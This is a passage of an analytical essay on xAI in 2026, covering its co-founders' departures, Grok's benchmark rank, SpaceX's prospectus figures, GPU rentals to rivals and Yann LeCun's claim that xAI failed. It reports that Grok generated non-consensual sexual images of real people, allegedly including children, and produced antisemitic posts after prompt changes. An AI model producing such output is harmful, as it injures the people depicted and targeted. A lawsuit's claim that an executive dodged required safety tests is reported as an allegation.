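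Musk had a motive to say so, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would worry less about a planned reorganization than about top researchers walking out. TechCrunch suspected that he was trying to control the story, according to Newser, and Wu and Ba had presented their exits as their own choice. But Kay's reports of narrowed roles, staff cuts and Nordeen's lost access point toward Musk's version, and they did not come from Musk. The distinction between being pushed out and quitting may not have been sharp in practice. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit.

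According to Outlook Business, the Financial Times gave a more specific reason for Ba's exit, reporting tension within the technical team over demands to improve xAI's models as OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Nolan cited the same newspaper as reporting that Musk was frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbots with the personality of a friend or partner, which people used less than he expected. These accounts are secondhand, but they are plausible because Grok 4 had fallen well behind Gemini 3 Pro by the end of November, and Grok 5 was late.

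This explanation also fits the later exits. Dai, Zhang and Kroiss had all worked on coding tools that Musk said could not compete. Zhang also ran Imagine and Pohlen ran Macrohard, the two projects whose progress privately frustrated Musk. Four of the last five co-founders to leave had therefore worked on products that he considered disappointing, which would be a strange coincidence if they had all left for unrelated personal reasons. The pattern doesn't show whether Musk dismissed them or they gave up on satisfying him, but in either case the products were already weak when they left.

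Field reported for The Verge, in *xAI Faces Major Staff Exodus as Cofounders and Employees Depart Amid Restructuring*, that some former employees had different complaints, about Grok's direction and weak safety work. Public evidence supported the safety complaint. Around the end of 2025, users had flooded X with sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, allegedly including children. xAI was slow to respond before it said it had blocked them.

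In June 2026, a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank claimed in a lawsuit that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, Claims Journal reported in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The claim is only one side's account, but he made it in court, where xAI could contest it.

Safety concerns are still a poor explanation for the co-founders' exits. None of the seven is known to have complained about safety when leaving, and Ba, who was responsible for it, praised the team as he left. He may have been unable to get Musk to take safety seriously, or he may have contributed to the weak safety work himself. The complaints are better evidence of working conditions at xAI, and of why some less senior staff left, than of why Pohlen or Kroiss did.

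The merger may also have mattered, mostly because of its timing. It turned shares in a private AI company into shares in SpaceX, which employees would soon be able to sell much more easily. Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told Kay that founders who leave together either are cashing out, which suggests they think the company is overpriced, or have lost faith in its management. Some executives could take cash from the deal, but it is unclear whether any co-founder did. Leaving just before a stock-market listing can cost people money if they have shares they will receive only by staying. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, said companies usually take steps to keep their top people at such times.

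xAI appears to have done the opposite, which again suggests that Musk did not much want to keep them. The merger probably made that easier for him. SpaceX gave him money, managers and engineers from outside xAI, so he depended less on its founding team than he had a year earlier. It may also have made xAI less appealing to people who had joined a startup. But there is less evidence that the merger drove the co-founders away than that they worked on products Musk found disappointing.

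Elson thought the exits would hurt xAI even if Musk had fired everyone, because the value of such a company lies in the people who built it. Nary likewise called xAI's top AI talent "probably the most valuable part" of the company. Neither studies AI, and both spoke within days of the last exit, too early to see its effects on xAI's models.

### All eleven departures

In early April, Kay named no new employer for any of the last seven co-founders to leave. Some of the dates below are when a departure was announced or reported, and the last column counts the co-founders other than Musk who were still at xAI.

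| Date | Co-founder | Reason given | Next post | Still at xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Kyle Kosic | None | OpenAI | 10 |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | To work on AI for formal mathematics | Morph Labs, then Math Inc. | 9 |
| August 13, 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | To support AI safety research and startups | Babuschkin Ventures | 8 |
| January 20, 2026 | Greg Yang | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI | 7 |
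| February 9, 2026 | Tony Wu | "Next chapter" | Not reported | 6 |
| February 10, 2026 | Jimmy Ba | None | Not reported | 5 |
| Late February 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Not reported | Not reported | 4 |
| By mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai | Not reported | Not reported | 3 |
| March 12, 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Not reported | Not reported | 2 |
| March 25, 2026 (reported) | Manuel Kroiss | Not reported | Not reported | 1 |
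| March 27, 2026 | Ross Nordeen | None | Not reported | 0 |

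## xAI's models and finances when LeCun spoke, April to June 2026

When LeCun called xAI a failure on June 18, 2026, the company was well behind other AI laboratories but in no danger of running out of money. Its best model ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, had lost about $27 million a day in the first quarter. But SpaceX had just agreed to rent computers to Anthropic and Google for about $26 billion a year and completed the largest stock-market listing ever.

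### Grok 4.3

xAI released Grok 4.3 on April 30, about a month after the last co-founder left. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave it a score of 53, which was 4 points more than the latest version of its predecessor, Grok 4.20. It came just above Muse Spark, from Meta, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not one of Anthropic's top models.

By June 7, Grok 4.3 ranked 12th of 85 models, according to a copy of the index in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Some companies had several models ahead of it, but the table lists only each company's best model and stops at xAI.

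| Rank | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57.2 |
| 6 | Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 56.6 |
| 8 | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 54.7 |
| 9 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 53.8 |
| 12 | Grok 4.3 | xAI | 53.2 |

xAI was therefore seventh among companies, behind three Chinese ones as well as the three big American laboratories. Eleven months earlier, Grok 4 had been first. The gap to Claude Opus 4.8 was about 8 points, twice what xAI had gained between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3.

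However, xAI was only 4 points behind Google, and hardly anyone would call Google's AI work a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of everyone else. Artificial Analysis later rebuilt the index, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores only 56 on the new version. Only two companies had a model above 50 on that version in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). These were almost certainly Anthropic and OpenAI, which would mean that neither Google nor xAI had one.

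One part of the index, GDPval-AA, gives a better idea of what the gap meant in practice. Models do tasks from real jobs, using the web and a computer's command line, and receive an Elo rating like a chess player's. If one model is rated $d$ points below another, its expected share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Grok 4.3 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1500, 276 points below GPT-5.5, so it would be expected to do the better job about 17% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1753 in a late-April copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the figure is about 19%. GDPval-AA counts toward the index, so these results don't independently confirm Grok's rank. They do show fast improvement, since Grok 4.20 was rated only 1179 and Grok 4.3 overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

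Grok also had strengths. It scored 98% on a test of customer support for a telephone company, and Grok 4.20 was still the model least likely to make up an answer when it didn't know one, with Grok 4.3 a little worse. xAI had cut its prices by about 40% for the text a customer sends and 60% for the text the model writes. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 was one of the cheaper models at its level of ability. A company can do good business selling a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best, but this isn't what Musk set out to do in 2023.

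SpaceX gave investors a more flattering description of Grok, calling it "one of the world's most advanced frontier models". Its main evidence was Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts. But SpaceX said Grok had reached the frontier on this test within two years of its first release, so that result dated from November 2025 at the latest. SpaceX's description was fair for Grok 4 in the summer of 2025 but out of date by June 2026. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as "long stuck in AI's second tier".

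Grok 4.3 is poor evidence of how the departures affected xAI. Seven of the eleven co-founders were still at the company in early February, less than three months before the model's release, and probably did some of the work on it. Its mediocre rank reflects their work at least as much as their replacements'. The new team's first big test would be the overdue Grok 5, which xAI was still training on Colossus 2 in early June.

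### What the AI segment earned and lost

Until 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on leaks for xAI's finances. That changed on May 20, when SpaceX published its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Fortune (2026) called it the first official look at SpaceX's finances. SpaceX amended it on June 3, and these are its figures for the AI segment, in millions of dollars:

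| | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 727 | 818 | 3,201 |
| Research and development | 908 | 2,379 | 5,064 |
| Operating loss | 936 | 2,469 | 6,355 |
| Capital spending | 2,567 | 7,723 | 12,727 |

The operating loss is the amount by which running costs exceed revenue, before interest and taxes. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets, here mostly data centers and chips, and counts toward the loss only gradually, as they depreciate. For every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, the segment had about $4 of running costs and another $9 of capital spending.

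Most of the growth in the loss came from the cost of computing equipment. Research and development cost $1,471 million more than a year earlier, and $908 million of that was depreciation of AI chips. Pay for the segment's research staff rose by $262 million. Heavy losses are normal for a young AI company that is building data centers, so they are weak evidence by themselves that xAI is failing. Its revenue growth of 12.5% in a year is stronger evidence, because its rivals were growing several times faster.

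Even the $818 million overstates xAI's size, because the segment also includes X. It combines the social network's advertising, subscriptions and data licensing with Grok subscriptions and what developers pay to use Grok in their own software. In 2023 and 2024, nearly all of the segment's revenue came from X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that the whole segment now earned about a third less in a quarter than Twitter alone once had.

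SpaceX did not publish Grok's revenue separately. X and Grok subscriptions together brought in $177 million more than a year earlier, while advertising revenue on X fell by $100 million, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its advertising system. At the end of March, 1.9 million people paid for a Grok plan and 4.4 million for an X plan. The number of Grok subscribers had roughly doubled in three months, though the March total included SuperGrok Lite, a plan that was not in the December count.

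The segment also includes X's costs, so not all of the loss was xAI's. Most of it probably was, because research and development cost almost as much as the entire loss, and SpaceX said that spending was mainly for training Grok and building new AI products.

Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, 130% more than in the first, and its first operating profit, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, nearly six times that of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X. OpenAI's last comparable figure was for 2025, when its annualized revenue passed $20 billion, or about $5 billion a quarter, according to the company.

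Grok did better on users than on revenue. In March, 117 million people used its AI features, up from 89 million in December. Many of them probably found it through X, which together with Grok had about 550 million monthly users. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT the previous October. A monthly count includes people who used a product only once that month, so the real gap between Grok and ChatGPT was wider than the difference between these figures.

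### Renting Colossus to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting part of Colossus to Anthropic. Verdict reported that the deal started with at least 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and later grew to include Colossus 2. SpaceX said the total was about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

Google followed Anthropic on June 5 with its own deal for computing capacity from SpaceX. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a price of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment. Virginia Business reported that if SpaceX did not deliver them all by September 30, Google could end the deal after a one-month grace period or pay proportionally less.

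| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full rent | $1.25 billion a month | $920 million a month |
| Full rent starts | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Contract ends | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Early exit for either side | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 |
| Full rent over the whole term | About $44 billion | About $30 billion |

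Anthropic and Google both pay a reduced fee until the full rent starts. Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month per GPU, more than twice Anthropic's rate of about $3,800, perhaps because Google is getting newer chips.

At the full rates, SpaceX would receive $6.5 billion a quarter, which is 2.6 times the AI segment's operating loss in the first quarter and 84% of its capital spending. Anthropic's rent alone would be more than four times the segment's revenue that quarter. Fortune (2026) noted that the two contracts together could bring in more in a year than all of SpaceX did in 2025.

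The rent would not necessarily make the segment highly profitable, because SpaceX still had to provide some of the chips and has to power and maintain all of them. Cash use is a better guide here than the operating loss. Excluding depreciation and pay in shares, the segment's running costs exceeded its revenue by $609 million in the first quarter. Including capital spending, it used about $8.3 billion in cash. If the rentals added no costs and SpaceX kept building at the same pace, the full rent would cover 78% of that and leave a gap of about $1.8 billion a quarter.

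The gap would be much bigger in 2026. Anthropic would pay the full rent for six months and Google for three, a total of about $10.3 billion plus the reduced fees before that. At the first quarter's pace, the segment's capital spending for the year would be $31 billion.

The later income was also far from certain. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter article (capefearadvisors, 2026), argued that the Google contract committed less money than the reported $30 billion, and that SpaceX had to spend its own cash before the rent arrived. The exit terms support this. If Anthropic and Google gave notice as soon as they could, Anthropic would be gone by about early November 2026 and Google by the end of March 2027. SpaceX would then collect roughly $5 billion in full rent from each, out of a possible total of more than $70 billion.

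According to the May 20 prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted, either side could end the Anthropic deal on 90 days' notice. That version did not mention an initial period. The initial three months first appeared in the June version.

### Spare machines or a second business?

The rentals look bad for xAI if they mean it had no use for its own machines. Fortune described the capacity as unused, and iAfrica wrote that Anthropic was renting everything available at Colossus 1. SpaceX told investors that more computing power leads directly to more intelligent AI. If SpaceX believed this and xAI could have used the chips well, it is odd that SpaceX rented so many of them to Anthropic, which had the best model in the world.

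The rivals renting xAI's spare chips had more customers than they could easily serve. Google described its contract as a short-term bridge while it dealt with unexpectedly strong demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents at work, according to a summary by Particle News. Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling in a quarter, and each new customer added to its need for chips.

An AI company can rent computers to its competitors without having failed. Google has done it for years, and Anthropic is one of its customers. SpaceX said it had kept enough capacity to train and run its own models, and the exit terms allow it to take the chips back if Grok needs them. Chips lose value quickly even when idle, so it is better to rent them out than to leave them unused. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* took the favorable view that the Anthropic deal had immediately made SpaceX a "major hyperscale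 landlord", meaning that it now rented out computing on roughly the scale of the biggest cloud companies.

SpaceX could also sell its ability to build data centers unusually fast. It had the first part of Colossus 2 running in 91 days, a month less than Colossus 1 had taken, and said a much smaller new data center usually takes about two years. xAI built both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 after Kosic left.

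I think the rentals were probably a good deal for SpaceX, which earned money from expensive equipment that xAI did not need at the time. But they are a bad sign for Grok, because a lab with a leading model and fast-growing demand would have wanted most of those chips for itself. LeCun claimed that xAI could not compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the state of Grok matters more to that claim than the rent. xAI was trying to fix its weakness in coding tools, since SpaceX had also bought an option in April to acquire Cursor.

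### The stock-market listing

SpaceX's shares were due to start trading on June 12, six days before LeCun's interview, and Granda (2026) noted in *SpaceX Update* that the company was public by June 17. In its June 3 prospectus, SpaceX offered about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135. At that price, it would raise $75 billion, or $74.4 billion after fees, and the company would be worth about $1.77 trillion.

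Investors' enthusiasm for the shares showed confidence in SpaceX, and only indirectly in xAI. Starlink, the satellite internet business, brought in more than two-thirds of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter and was its only profitable division. But SpaceX also promoted AI to investors, estimating that it made up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion in markets the company could eventually sell to. Buyers might have wanted Starlink, the rockets, the data centers or a stake in whatever Musk does next, so we can infer very little from their enthusiasm about what they thought of Grok.

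Starlink's division had an operating profit of $1.2 billion in the first quarter, less than half of what the AI segment lost, so SpaceX could not pay for xAI out of its other profits. It had been borrowing instead, and owed $29.1 billion at the end of March. Of this, $20 billion was a short-term loan that it had taken out that month, mostly to pay off older debts of X and xAI, including xAI notes with an interest rate of 12.5%, a rate lenders normally demand only from risky borrowers.

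SpaceX had to use money from the listing to repay the new loan within six months. That would leave about $54 billion, and SpaceX listed AI computing first among its plans for the proceeds. That money alone could have covered the AI segment's cash use at the first quarter's rate for about a year and a half, without any rent from Anthropic or Google. However, SpaceX also wanted some of it for rockets and satellites.

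Musk would also control how the money was spent, because he would hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. The new shareholders could not stop him from spending heavily on xAI, even if they agreed with LeCun.

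## LeCun's judgment of June 2026 and its parts

LeCun gave CNBC his opinion of xAI on June 18, 2026, at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. His few sentences make five separate claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. The founders' departure was a fact. LeCun's explanations of why Musk would struggle to hire and why he was renting out computers are inferences, and the claim that xAI would not keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic is a forecast.

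### What LeCun said

Published accounts differ on the wording of LeCun's most important sentence. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) quotes him as saying xAI had failed "because the founding team has" and completes the sentence with its own word, "departed". The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* quotes him as saying the team "has left, or was fired". The two versions are consistent if LeCun said the longer one and TechSpot shortened it.

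LeCun left open whether the researchers quit or were fired, which was sensible, because Musk probably pushed out some of the eleven and others clearly left by choice. The difference matters because resignations would reflect what well-informed people thought of xAI's prospects. Firings would reflect what Musk thought of the researchers' work, and a company can get better after firing people.

| Claim | LeCun's words | Kind of claim |
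|---|---|---|
| The founders are gone | "has left, or was fired" | Fact |
| Musk treated them badly | "not behaved in sort of very good ways" | Inference about events inside xAI |
| Musk therefore can't easily hire top researchers | "very, very difficult" | Inference about cause and effect |
| xAI rents out its computers because nothing else recovers the cost | "the only way he can recoup the cost" | Fact about the rentals, inference about the motive |
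| xAI will not compete at the frontier | Reported only in paraphrase | Forecast |

Apart from the remark about renting, these claims form a chain: xAI has lost the people who built its models, others won't replace them because of how Musk behaved, and so the company can't catch up. The whole chain is less certain than any single step. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is only about half. But xAI could also fail to catch up for reasons unrelated to Musk's behavior, so doubts about how he treated people don't refute the forecast.

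### Did Musk treat the founders badly?

LeCun gave no example in the remarks these outlets quoted. He referred to the "previous team", which could mean the eleven co-founders or everyone who worked for them.

The co-founders' statements give the accusation little support. Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba all wrote warmly about Musk as they left, and Greg Yang, who left because of Lyme disease, offered to keep advising the company. Nolan pointed out that AI researchers often changed employers at the time, though not usually on the scale seen at xAI. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’*, wrote that none of the founders had said much when they left, which is weak evidence either way.

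The evidence for bad treatment comes mostly from people other than the founders. Former employees described working more than 100 hours a week, and Business Insider reported that xAI had abruptly cut off Ross Nordeen's access to its systems. Dellinger took that report as a sign that LeCun was right about Musk as a boss. On the day Guodong Zhang said he had left, Musk also announced that xAI "was not built right". Anyone who had spent almost three years building it could reasonably have taken that as an insult.

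Musk was probably harsh with some of the eleven co-founders, and the long hours were hard on many more people. There is no good evidence that he mistreated most of the founders. LeCun's wording was mild enough to be true if only a few were treated badly, but a few cases would be weaker evidence that top researchers in general won't work for Musk.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Nine days before the interview, a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Kim blames Jimmy Ba, one of the eleven co-founders, and says that Musk wanted proper safety testing. This weakens what at first appears to be the strongest evidence for LeCun's claim of bad treatment.

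Kim's account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and says he lived in the office for the first four months. He built Starfleet Academy, a platform for collecting training data and evaluating models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Ba. His team then built Nebula, which researchers used to inspect model behavior and compare experiments.

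Kim says that after his promotion he repeatedly complained that xAI was giving safety too little attention and money. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. That July he proposed stricter tests of Grok's biological knowledge and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He had also begun a study of Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser.

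Kim says Ba told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that "AI safety is useless". He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid safety tests required by European Union rules, and that Musk had to step in. Ba fired Kim at a meeting on September 15, the week Kim was due to present his findings to xAI's leaders. Kim says Ba made several false accusations at the meeting and then took them back.

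Kim attributes Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model, and says Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke". Such instructions are text given to a model before it answers. A company can change them in minutes without retraining the model, but a badly chosen sentence can affect a huge number of answers at once.

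eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had yet tested these allegations. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Kim is suing the two companies and not Ba personally.

Kim has interests of his own. He is asking for damages, and a week before he sued, he became president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The center's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), praised his work on Grok and did not mention that xAI had fired him. Kim says he raised his concerns with Hendrycks at the time, so Hendrycks could confirm or deny some of the allegations, but the two are now colleagues. Kim's lawyers may also have had tactical reasons to limit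 their criticism of Musk. If Musk wanted safety tests, Kim looks like a loyal employee trying to carry out the chief executive's wishes.

Even if Kim wins, that would not prove that Musk mistreated the founders. Under California's whistleblower law, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct he reported was illegal, and xAI can be liable for what Ba did whether or not Musk approved. If Kim's account is accurate, Ba, who was part of the "previous team" that LeCun said Musk had treated badly, mistreated an employee himself. Musk would still bear some responsibility, because he ran the company and had put Ba in charge of safety.

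If Ba ignored Musk's orders on safety, as the lawsuit alleges, Musk had a legitimate reason to want him gone. But reports from the time of Ba's departure concerned weak models and slow products, and none mentioned a dispute in which Musk demanded more safety.

### Would top researchers still work for Musk?

Musk's reputation could deter researchers by lowering the pay they expect to receive, as well as by making them dislike him. AI companies usually pay researchers partly in shares that they receive over several years. If a company promises $20 million in shares over four years, a quarter at the end of each year, a researcher who expects to be fired after a year can count on only $5 million. Musk would then have to offer much more than a rival with a gentler reputation to make the job equally attractive.

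Kim's decision to join shows that reputation can matter in other ways. He says he chose xAI over its competitors largely because of its professed commitment to safety, which he discussed with Zhang and Hendrycks before accepting. After the antisemitic posts and the sexual images, an engineer with the same priorities would have had much more reason to go elsewhere.

By June there was mixed evidence about xAI's hiring. In March the company had hired two people from Cursor, but Musk had also gone back to old applications. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted his admission that xAI had rejected "many talented people", some without an interview. This suggests that xAI once had more good applicants than it hired. It might also mean that strong new applicants had become scarce, since a company with plenty of them has less need to return to people it turned down.

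Hiring was difficult for xAI's competitors too. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the pool of AI specialists as extremely limited, and Meta's enormous pay offers also suggested a shortage. LeCun may therefore have blamed Musk's behavior for a problem partly caused by this shortage. A company in seventh place would also find it harder to attract ambitious researchers than one in first place, even if they liked its chief executive.

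But Musk had a lot to offer recruits. xAI had far more computing power than most laboratories, and its new owner, SpaceX, had just raised about $75 billion and had shares that were now easy to sell. SpaceX could also bring in large teams by buying companies, such as Cursor, which it already had an option to acquire, so Musk wouldn't have to persuade each person to apply. People who join through an acquisition can still leave, unless the deal gives them a reason to stay.

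LeCun was better placed to judge this than most outsiders because he was building a laboratory himself and had probably talked to researchers who had considered working for Musk. He was also competing with xAI for the same people. His claim was plausible in June but not well established. Who xAI managed to hire over the following months is a better test of it than anything known at the time.

### Renting out computers and competing at the frontier

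LeCun was clearly right that other companies were paying to rent xAI's computers, and nearly right that Musk had no other way to recover their cost, at least in the short run. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment spent more than nine times its revenue on data centers, chips and other long-lasting assets. Even if Grok and X had cost nothing to run, they would have needed over two years to bring in what the segment invested in those three months.

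The word "only" is still too strong. SpaceX could have kept the chips for Grok and paid for them with the money from its stock-market listing, hoping that a better model would earn more later. That would have been riskier, because investors' money pays for computers without recovering their cost. Musk may have decided that renting the machines to Anthropic and Google was a better use of them.

According to Dellinger, LeCun regarded xAI as little more than a business that rents out data centers. Techzine, a technology news site, similarly wrote that xAI was renting out capacity rather than becoming a leading model developer. That goes too far, because xAI was still training Grok 5 on Colossus 2. But Techzine also pointed out that few businesses had adopted Grok, whereas Anthropic had been particularly successful with business customers, which supports LeCun's forecast. This problem is separate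 from Grok's test scores, since companies don't quickly replace a tool that their staff use and their software depends on.

LeCun's forecast is vague. He apparently set no date and did not say whether competing meant having a model as good as the best or a comparable share of customers. Without a date, xAI could never prove him right by falling short, because its supporters could always wait for the next model. It could prove him wrong by matching the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same version of a broad test. Grok 4 had already done that for four weeks in the summer of 2025, so a fair test should require xAI to match them for longer or with more than one model.

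LeCun also judged xAI by whether it can keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, a standard he doesn't accept for AI as a whole. On stage at VivaTech, he called people who expect larger language models to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He conceded that these models were useful, and better than people at translation and some coding, but saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic won't get there with language models either. His claim that xAI can't keep up with those companies could be true even if he is wrong about language models.

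In the same talk, LeCun complained that the laboratories kept poaching one another's engineers and chasing the same benchmarks. If they are all building much the same thing, xAI could regain most of the knowledge it lost with its founders by hiring from a rival, which makes their departure look less serious. His forecast therefore depends heavily on his claim that Musk can't hire.

### The "bubble explosion"

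LeCun's warning of a "big bubble explosion" is a separate claim about the whole industry. He said that prices for AI services were rising and running costs were falling, but too slowly, so investors were still paying for most people's use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to charge more or cut their costs, or the bubble would burst. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue", which suggests that raising prices would be hard. LeCun also said that all these companies were losing money, though Anthropic reportedly expected its first operating profit that quarter. Dellinger added that investors can subsidize services for a long time, as they did with Uber until it had pushed out competitors and could raise its prices. A crash would hurt OpenAI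 and Anthropic as well as xAI, so the warning is little evidence of whether xAI can match them. It matters more for SpaceX's rental income, because Anthropic and Google can both leave their contracts early.

### LeCun's interests and Musk's answer

LeCun had both a business reason and a personal one to think badly of xAI. His startup, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. The Next Web reported that he thinks AI agents will not become generally reliable without them. If investors came to believe that language-model companies were failing, some might invest in AMI Labs instead. The Decoder pointed out that a crash could also make investors wary of AI in general, so bad news about his competitors would not always help him.

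LeCun has made much the same case since. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he explained at RAISE, another conference, why he had left Meta and thought language models were a dead end. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". He obviously isn't a fan of Anthropic, yet in June he named it as a company that xAI could not match. Someone who only wanted to talk down language models would have had little reason to make that distinction.

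His quarrel with Musk is more relevant, because it concerns Musk's companies specifically. In 2024 LeCun criticized the way Musk ran his company, and Musk responded, in Dellinger's paraphrase, by more or less asking who he was. LeCun is a prominent AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is best known for convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by looking for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Musk has also said that LeCun has been "out of touch with AI for a long time". The Decoder attributed the feud mostly to LeCun's dislike of Musk's politics. Dellinger suggested that LeCun may have assumed that Musk treats everyone the way he treated LeCun.

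An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. Let $F$ mean that xAI has failed and $S$ mean that someone says it has:

$$\frac{P(F\mid S)}{P(\text{not }F\mid S)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(S\mid F)}{P(S\mid \text{not }F)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the person is to make the claim if it is true with how likely they are to make it if it is false. Suppose your initial estimate is 50%. If a neutral expert would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing it from them should raise your estimate to 80%. A bitter rival might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise your estimate only to about 54%. If the rival would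 make the claim whether or not it were true, the fraction would equal 1, and hearing it would give you no reason to change your estimate in either direction.

LeCun's interests therefore matter most where we have to rely on his word. Other people have documented the founders' exits and the rental contracts, but his claims about how Musk behaved and whether researchers would work for Musk are harder to check and deserve more caution.

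By the same rule, Musk's remarks in March are more informative than LeCun's in June. Musk was about to sell SpaceX shares to the public and had a strong financial reason to praise xAI, yet he said that it had not been built right and that its coding tools could not compete. He did have one motive for criticizing the company, since doing so put some of the blame on people who were leaving.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX commented on LeCun's remarks, and Musk does not seem to have answered them publicly. His closest statements to a reply came earlier, in February and March, when he presented the exits as part of a reorganization and promised to rebuild xAI. He and LeCun disagreed about whether Musk could find the people to fix xAI, though both thought something had gone wrong with it.

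## Whether losing its founders shows that an AI company has failed

LeCun said that xAI had failed because its founding team had left. As a general rule this is wrong, since OpenAI has lost at least eight of its eleven founders and still makes some of the best AI models. But losing founders could make an AI company more likely to fail, or be a sign that it was already in trouble. If xAI's co-founders left because the company was behind, keeping them might not have helped much.

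### Founders at four laboratories

The table counts the chief executive as a founder of each company, so xAI has twelve founders here, including Musk.

| Company | Founders | Still there | Period | How the company fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 or 3 | December 2015 to late 2026 | Nearly 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Apparently all 7 | 2021 to late 2026 | Revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
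| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | 3 | February 2025 to January 2026 | Sought money at a $50 billion valuation from uneasy investors |
| xAI | 12 | 1 | March 2023 to March 2026 | Seventh among AI companies in June 2026 |

The technology writer M.G. Siegler counted eleven names in OpenAI's launch post of December 2015. Sam Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever ran the technical work, and the other seven were listed as "founding members". One of the seven was Durk (Diederik) Kingma, who published the Adam optimization algorithm with Jimmy Ba. Kingma has since left OpenAI, and Ba has left xAI, which he co-founded.

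Five of OpenAI's eleven founders, including Musk, had left before 2024. Three more left that year: Andrej Karpathy, who had already left once for Tesla; Sutskever, the chief scientist; and John Schulman, who had helped design ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Schulman's exit left three founders, and Sherwood News named them as Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. In 2026, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* listed only Altman and Brockman as remaining, so either Zaremba had left by then or The Next Web overlooked him. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Brockman was still president in October.

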